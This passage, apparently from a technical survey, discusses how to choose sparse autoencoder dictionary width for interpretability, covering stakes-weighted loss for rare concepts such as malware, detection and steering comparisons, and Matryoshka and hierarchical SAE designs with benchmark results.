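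Estimating need from text causes two problems. First, color words often don't refer to colors, as with "orange" the fruit or "Green" the surname. Second, the test is circular if the SAE was trained on the same text. Training gives the most weight to whatever is common in that text, so the features are bound to suit the estimated need. Estimating need from different text would help, unless both texts share the same bias.

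### Rare concepts with high stakes

A need distribution measures how often something comes up, not how much it matters. The difference may be small for everyday vocabulary, but in a safety audit the most important thing to find might appear once in a million texts.

Suppose 90 percent of the code a model sees is ordinary, 9 percent is security research and 1 percent is malware, and there is room for only two features. One pair of categories then has to share a feature. We can weight each mistake by its stakes, written s:

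$$\text{average loss} = \sum_m p(m)\, s(m)\, \log_2\frac{1}{p(m \mid w)}$$

Here p(m) is how often category m occurs, and p(m|w) is the probability that a listener gives to it after hearing its word w. If security research and malware share a feature, for example, the listener gives malware a probability of 10 percent, which is a loss of 3.32 bits each time malware appears. The table compares the three possible divisions:

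| Categories that share a feature | Loss if all mistakes count equally | Loss if mistakes about malware count 100 times |
|---|---|---|
| Security research and malware | 0.05 | 3.34 |
| Ordinary code and malware | 0.08 | 6.52 |
| Ordinary code and security research | 0.44 | 0.44 |

If only frequency matters, malware and security research should share a feature. Once a mistake about malware counts more than about 13 times as much as any other, malware should have its own feature, even though this blurs a distinction that comes up nine times as often.

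Weighting the loss keeps the listener's beliefs realistic. Multiplying the need for malware by 100 and using the ordinary formula would distort them. After hearing the shared word for security research and malware, the listener would think malware 92 percent likely, when the true figure is 10 percent. The loss would then be almost the same whether malware had its own feature or shared one with security research.

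A wider dictionary does not guarantee a feature for a rare concept. Korznikov and colleagues created artificial data from 3,200 known features, which appeared in anywhere from about 1 in 16 inputs to 1 in 300,000. They then trained SAEs with exactly 3,200 features on this data. Three of the four SAE designs recovered only 7 to 9 percent of the true features, almost all of them among the most common. The fourth, TopK, recovered 43 percent. All four explained about 71 percent of the variance, so the missing features could not be detected from this usual measure of reconstruction.

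This happens because the loss is an average over inputs. At equal strength, the rarest features in this experiment contribute about 20,000 times less to the loss than the most common ones. An auditor could compensate by training the SAE on text that contains far more malware than usual. This has much the same effect as weighting the errors, but the auditor has to know in advance which rare things matter.

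### Discovery, detection and steering

Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that SAEs are most useful for finding concepts that researchers could not have specified beforehand. Examples include the concepts that predict which news headlines attract readers and those that a model represents after writing the first line of a poem. These concepts can be familiar. A researcher may know what surprise is without guessing that it makes people click on headlines.

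This job favors a large dictionary with both broad and narrow features, since nobody knows in advance which level will contain the answer. But more features mean more false leads. If a researcher tests 1,000 features against reader numbers and accepts any result with less than a 5 percent probability of arising by chance, about 50 useless features will pass, compared with about 3,250 if the researcher tests 65,000. Filtering these out requires stricter tests and more data, so a small dictionary may give more reliable results when there are few headlines.

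People who already know which concept they want to detect often don't need an SAE. Peng, Movva and colleagues describe a comparison by Kantamneni and colleagues on 113 tasks, such as deciding whether a name belongs to a basketball player. Classifiers using SAE features did no better than those using the model's activations directly, even when examples were few or partly mislabeled. In a study by Wu and colleagues with 500 concepts, several simple methods, including asking a language model, detected concepts better than an SAE did. One reason is that an SAE can't add information to an activation, and usually loses some.

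SAE features may still be convenient for detection if a system already computes them. A developer can then choose the width by testing each dictionary on labeled examples, including the rare and borderline ones that matter for the job. Small differences between dictionaries may be noise. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) scored one SAE repeatedly with different random seeds. On a benchmark with 113 detection tasks and one feature per task, an accuracy difference above 0.004 between two single runs was probably real. On an older benchmark with 5 datasets, the threshold was 0.035. Retraining the SAE adds more variation.

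For steering, Wu and colleagues found that prompting and fine-tuning worked better than strengthening an SAE feature. Peng, Movva and colleagues note that newer SAE methods have become more competitive, and an SAE may still help researchers find something worth steering. The right width is one with a feature that changes the intended behavior and little else. A "dog" feature is enough if a chatbot should stop talking about dogs, but it is too broad if the chatbot should only stop recommending poodles. A successful edit is only weak evidence that the feature is one of the model's own units, because SAEs with random parts scored 0.73 on an editing test and fully trained ones scored 0.72.

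### Several levels in one dictionary

If different jobs need different levels of detail, a single dictionary could keep several of them. Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, designed an SAE that works like a set of Russian dolls. Their SAE for Gemma 2 2B has 65,536 features in a fixed order. During training, the first 2,048 features have to reconstruct each activation on their own, and so do the first 6,144, 14,336 and 30,720, as well as the full set. Apart from a small term that revives unused features, the loss adds up the errors at all five sizes:

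$$\text{loss} = \sum_m \lVert x - \hat{x}_m \rVert^2$$

where x̂_m is the reconstruction from the first m features.

This discourages absorption because the small dictionary can't use features that come later. In a standard SAE trained on children's stories, a feature for female words activated on "she", "girl" and names such as Lily. In a larger dictionary, the matching feature did not activate on "Lily", which had its own feature. In a Matryoshka SAE, the same gap would leave an error in every smaller dictionary without a "Lily" feature. A Matryoshka SAE with 25,000 features had both a feature for female names without gaps and separate features for Lily and Sue.

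Bussmann and colleagues compared their SAE with a BatchTopK SAE of the same width and an L0 of 40:

| | BatchTopK | Matryoshka |
|---|---|---|
| Absorption rate on the first-letter task | 0.49 | 0.05 |
| Features needed per first letter | 3 | 1 |
| Variance explained | 72% | 70% |
| Training time | 1 | about 1.5 |

The reduction in absorption is large, although it comes mainly from one spelling task. Bussmann and colleagues also report better concept detection at low L0 and large gains on two tests of how well features isolate a concept. Chanin's audit undermines both tests, because scores on one fell as training continued and the other ranked a perfect dictionary for artificial data below 11 of 35 trained SAEs. Chanin did not audit the absorption measure.

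With Matryoshka SAEs, someone still has to decide how many nested dictionaries to use and how wide to make each. Current benchmarks offer little help. Chanin trained four versions with different numbers of levels, using three random seeds for each, and only 7 of 34 measures reliably distinguished the versions. Four of those seven measured reconstruction. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) notes that nesting doesn't guarantee the same features from one training run to the next.

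### Explicit parents and children

A Matryoshka SAE doesn't record that "Lily" belongs under "female names". Other designs build such links into the dictionary. *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures* (Muchane, Richardson and colleagues, 2025) gives each broad feature its own small dictionary of 16 or 64 narrower features. At most one of these can be active at a time, and only while the broad feature is active. One feature for marriage, for example, has narrower features for divorce, engagement and weddings.

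This saves a lot of computation. A dictionary with about 16,000 broad features and 16 narrower ones under each has more than 250,000 narrow features. But only 32 broad features are active on a token, so the SAE computes only 32 × 16 = 512 of the narrow ones. One version reconstructed activations about as well as a standard SAE that needed four times as much computation. Absorption was lower, and the broad features depended less on language. When the researchers compared the eight strongest features for an English sentence with those for its French translation, an average of 8.4 out of 16 differed, compared with 9.8 for a standard SAE. Some features were still hard to interpret.

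The fixed structure is less natural. Every broad feature has the same number of narrower ones, whether it stands for dogs or for the word "the". Only one narrower feature under each broad one can be active at a time. This limit suits breeds of dog better than it suits marriage, because a text about marriage can mention an engagement and a divorce together.

Cao and colleagues let the SAE adjust the tree during training, so that features with more left to explain get more children. They count two features as parent and child only if the child is active solely when the parent is, and both features' directions help represent the child's concept. In GPT-2 Small, their SAE produced many more such pairs than a Matryoshka SAE and had similarly low absorption. That comparison favors their SAE, which they designed to meet this definition. Their design also leaves a large number of features that are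 never active.

### Taxonomies with words at every level

These dictionaries resemble a taxonomy such as "animal", "bird" and "sparrow". A Matryoshka SAE would ideally activate all three features for a sparrow, and the reader could choose among them. Someone who wants an overview could read only the first 2,048 features, much as most people say "dog" where a breeder would say "Norfolk terrier". The person who uses the SAE then shares the choice of detail with the person who trains it.

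Keeping several levels can make some of them worse. Suppose six equally common colors lie in a row and each meaning is an exact point. The best division into two words splits them in half, and the best division into three puts them in pairs:

- two words: 1, 2 and 3 together, then 4, 5 and 6
- three words: 1 and 2 together, then 3 and 4, then 5 and 6

The pair of 3 and 4 crosses the boundary between the halves, so a strict tree can't contain both divisions. If it keeps the halves, it can reach at most 1.46 bits of accuracy with three words, instead of 1.58. A Matryoshka SAE could avoid this loss, because its later features may cut across earlier ones.

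Real features often overlap without one containing the other. Zhang, Lin and colleagues studied groups of words that nest by spelling, such as words starting with "tw" within those starting with "t". For each group, they took the most specific feature that was active on at least 70 percent of its words. In 36 SAEs for Gemma 2 2B, the features kept the same strict nesting in only 0.8 percent of 58,104 cases. Often both groups had the same feature, or neither feature's range contained the other's. The "tw" group, for instance, ended up under the feature for "w". The test is rather strict, but it suggests that a tree with one parent per feature may be the wrong structure.

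Human vocabularies aren't strict trees either. A spaniel can be both a dog and a pet, but neither category contains the other.
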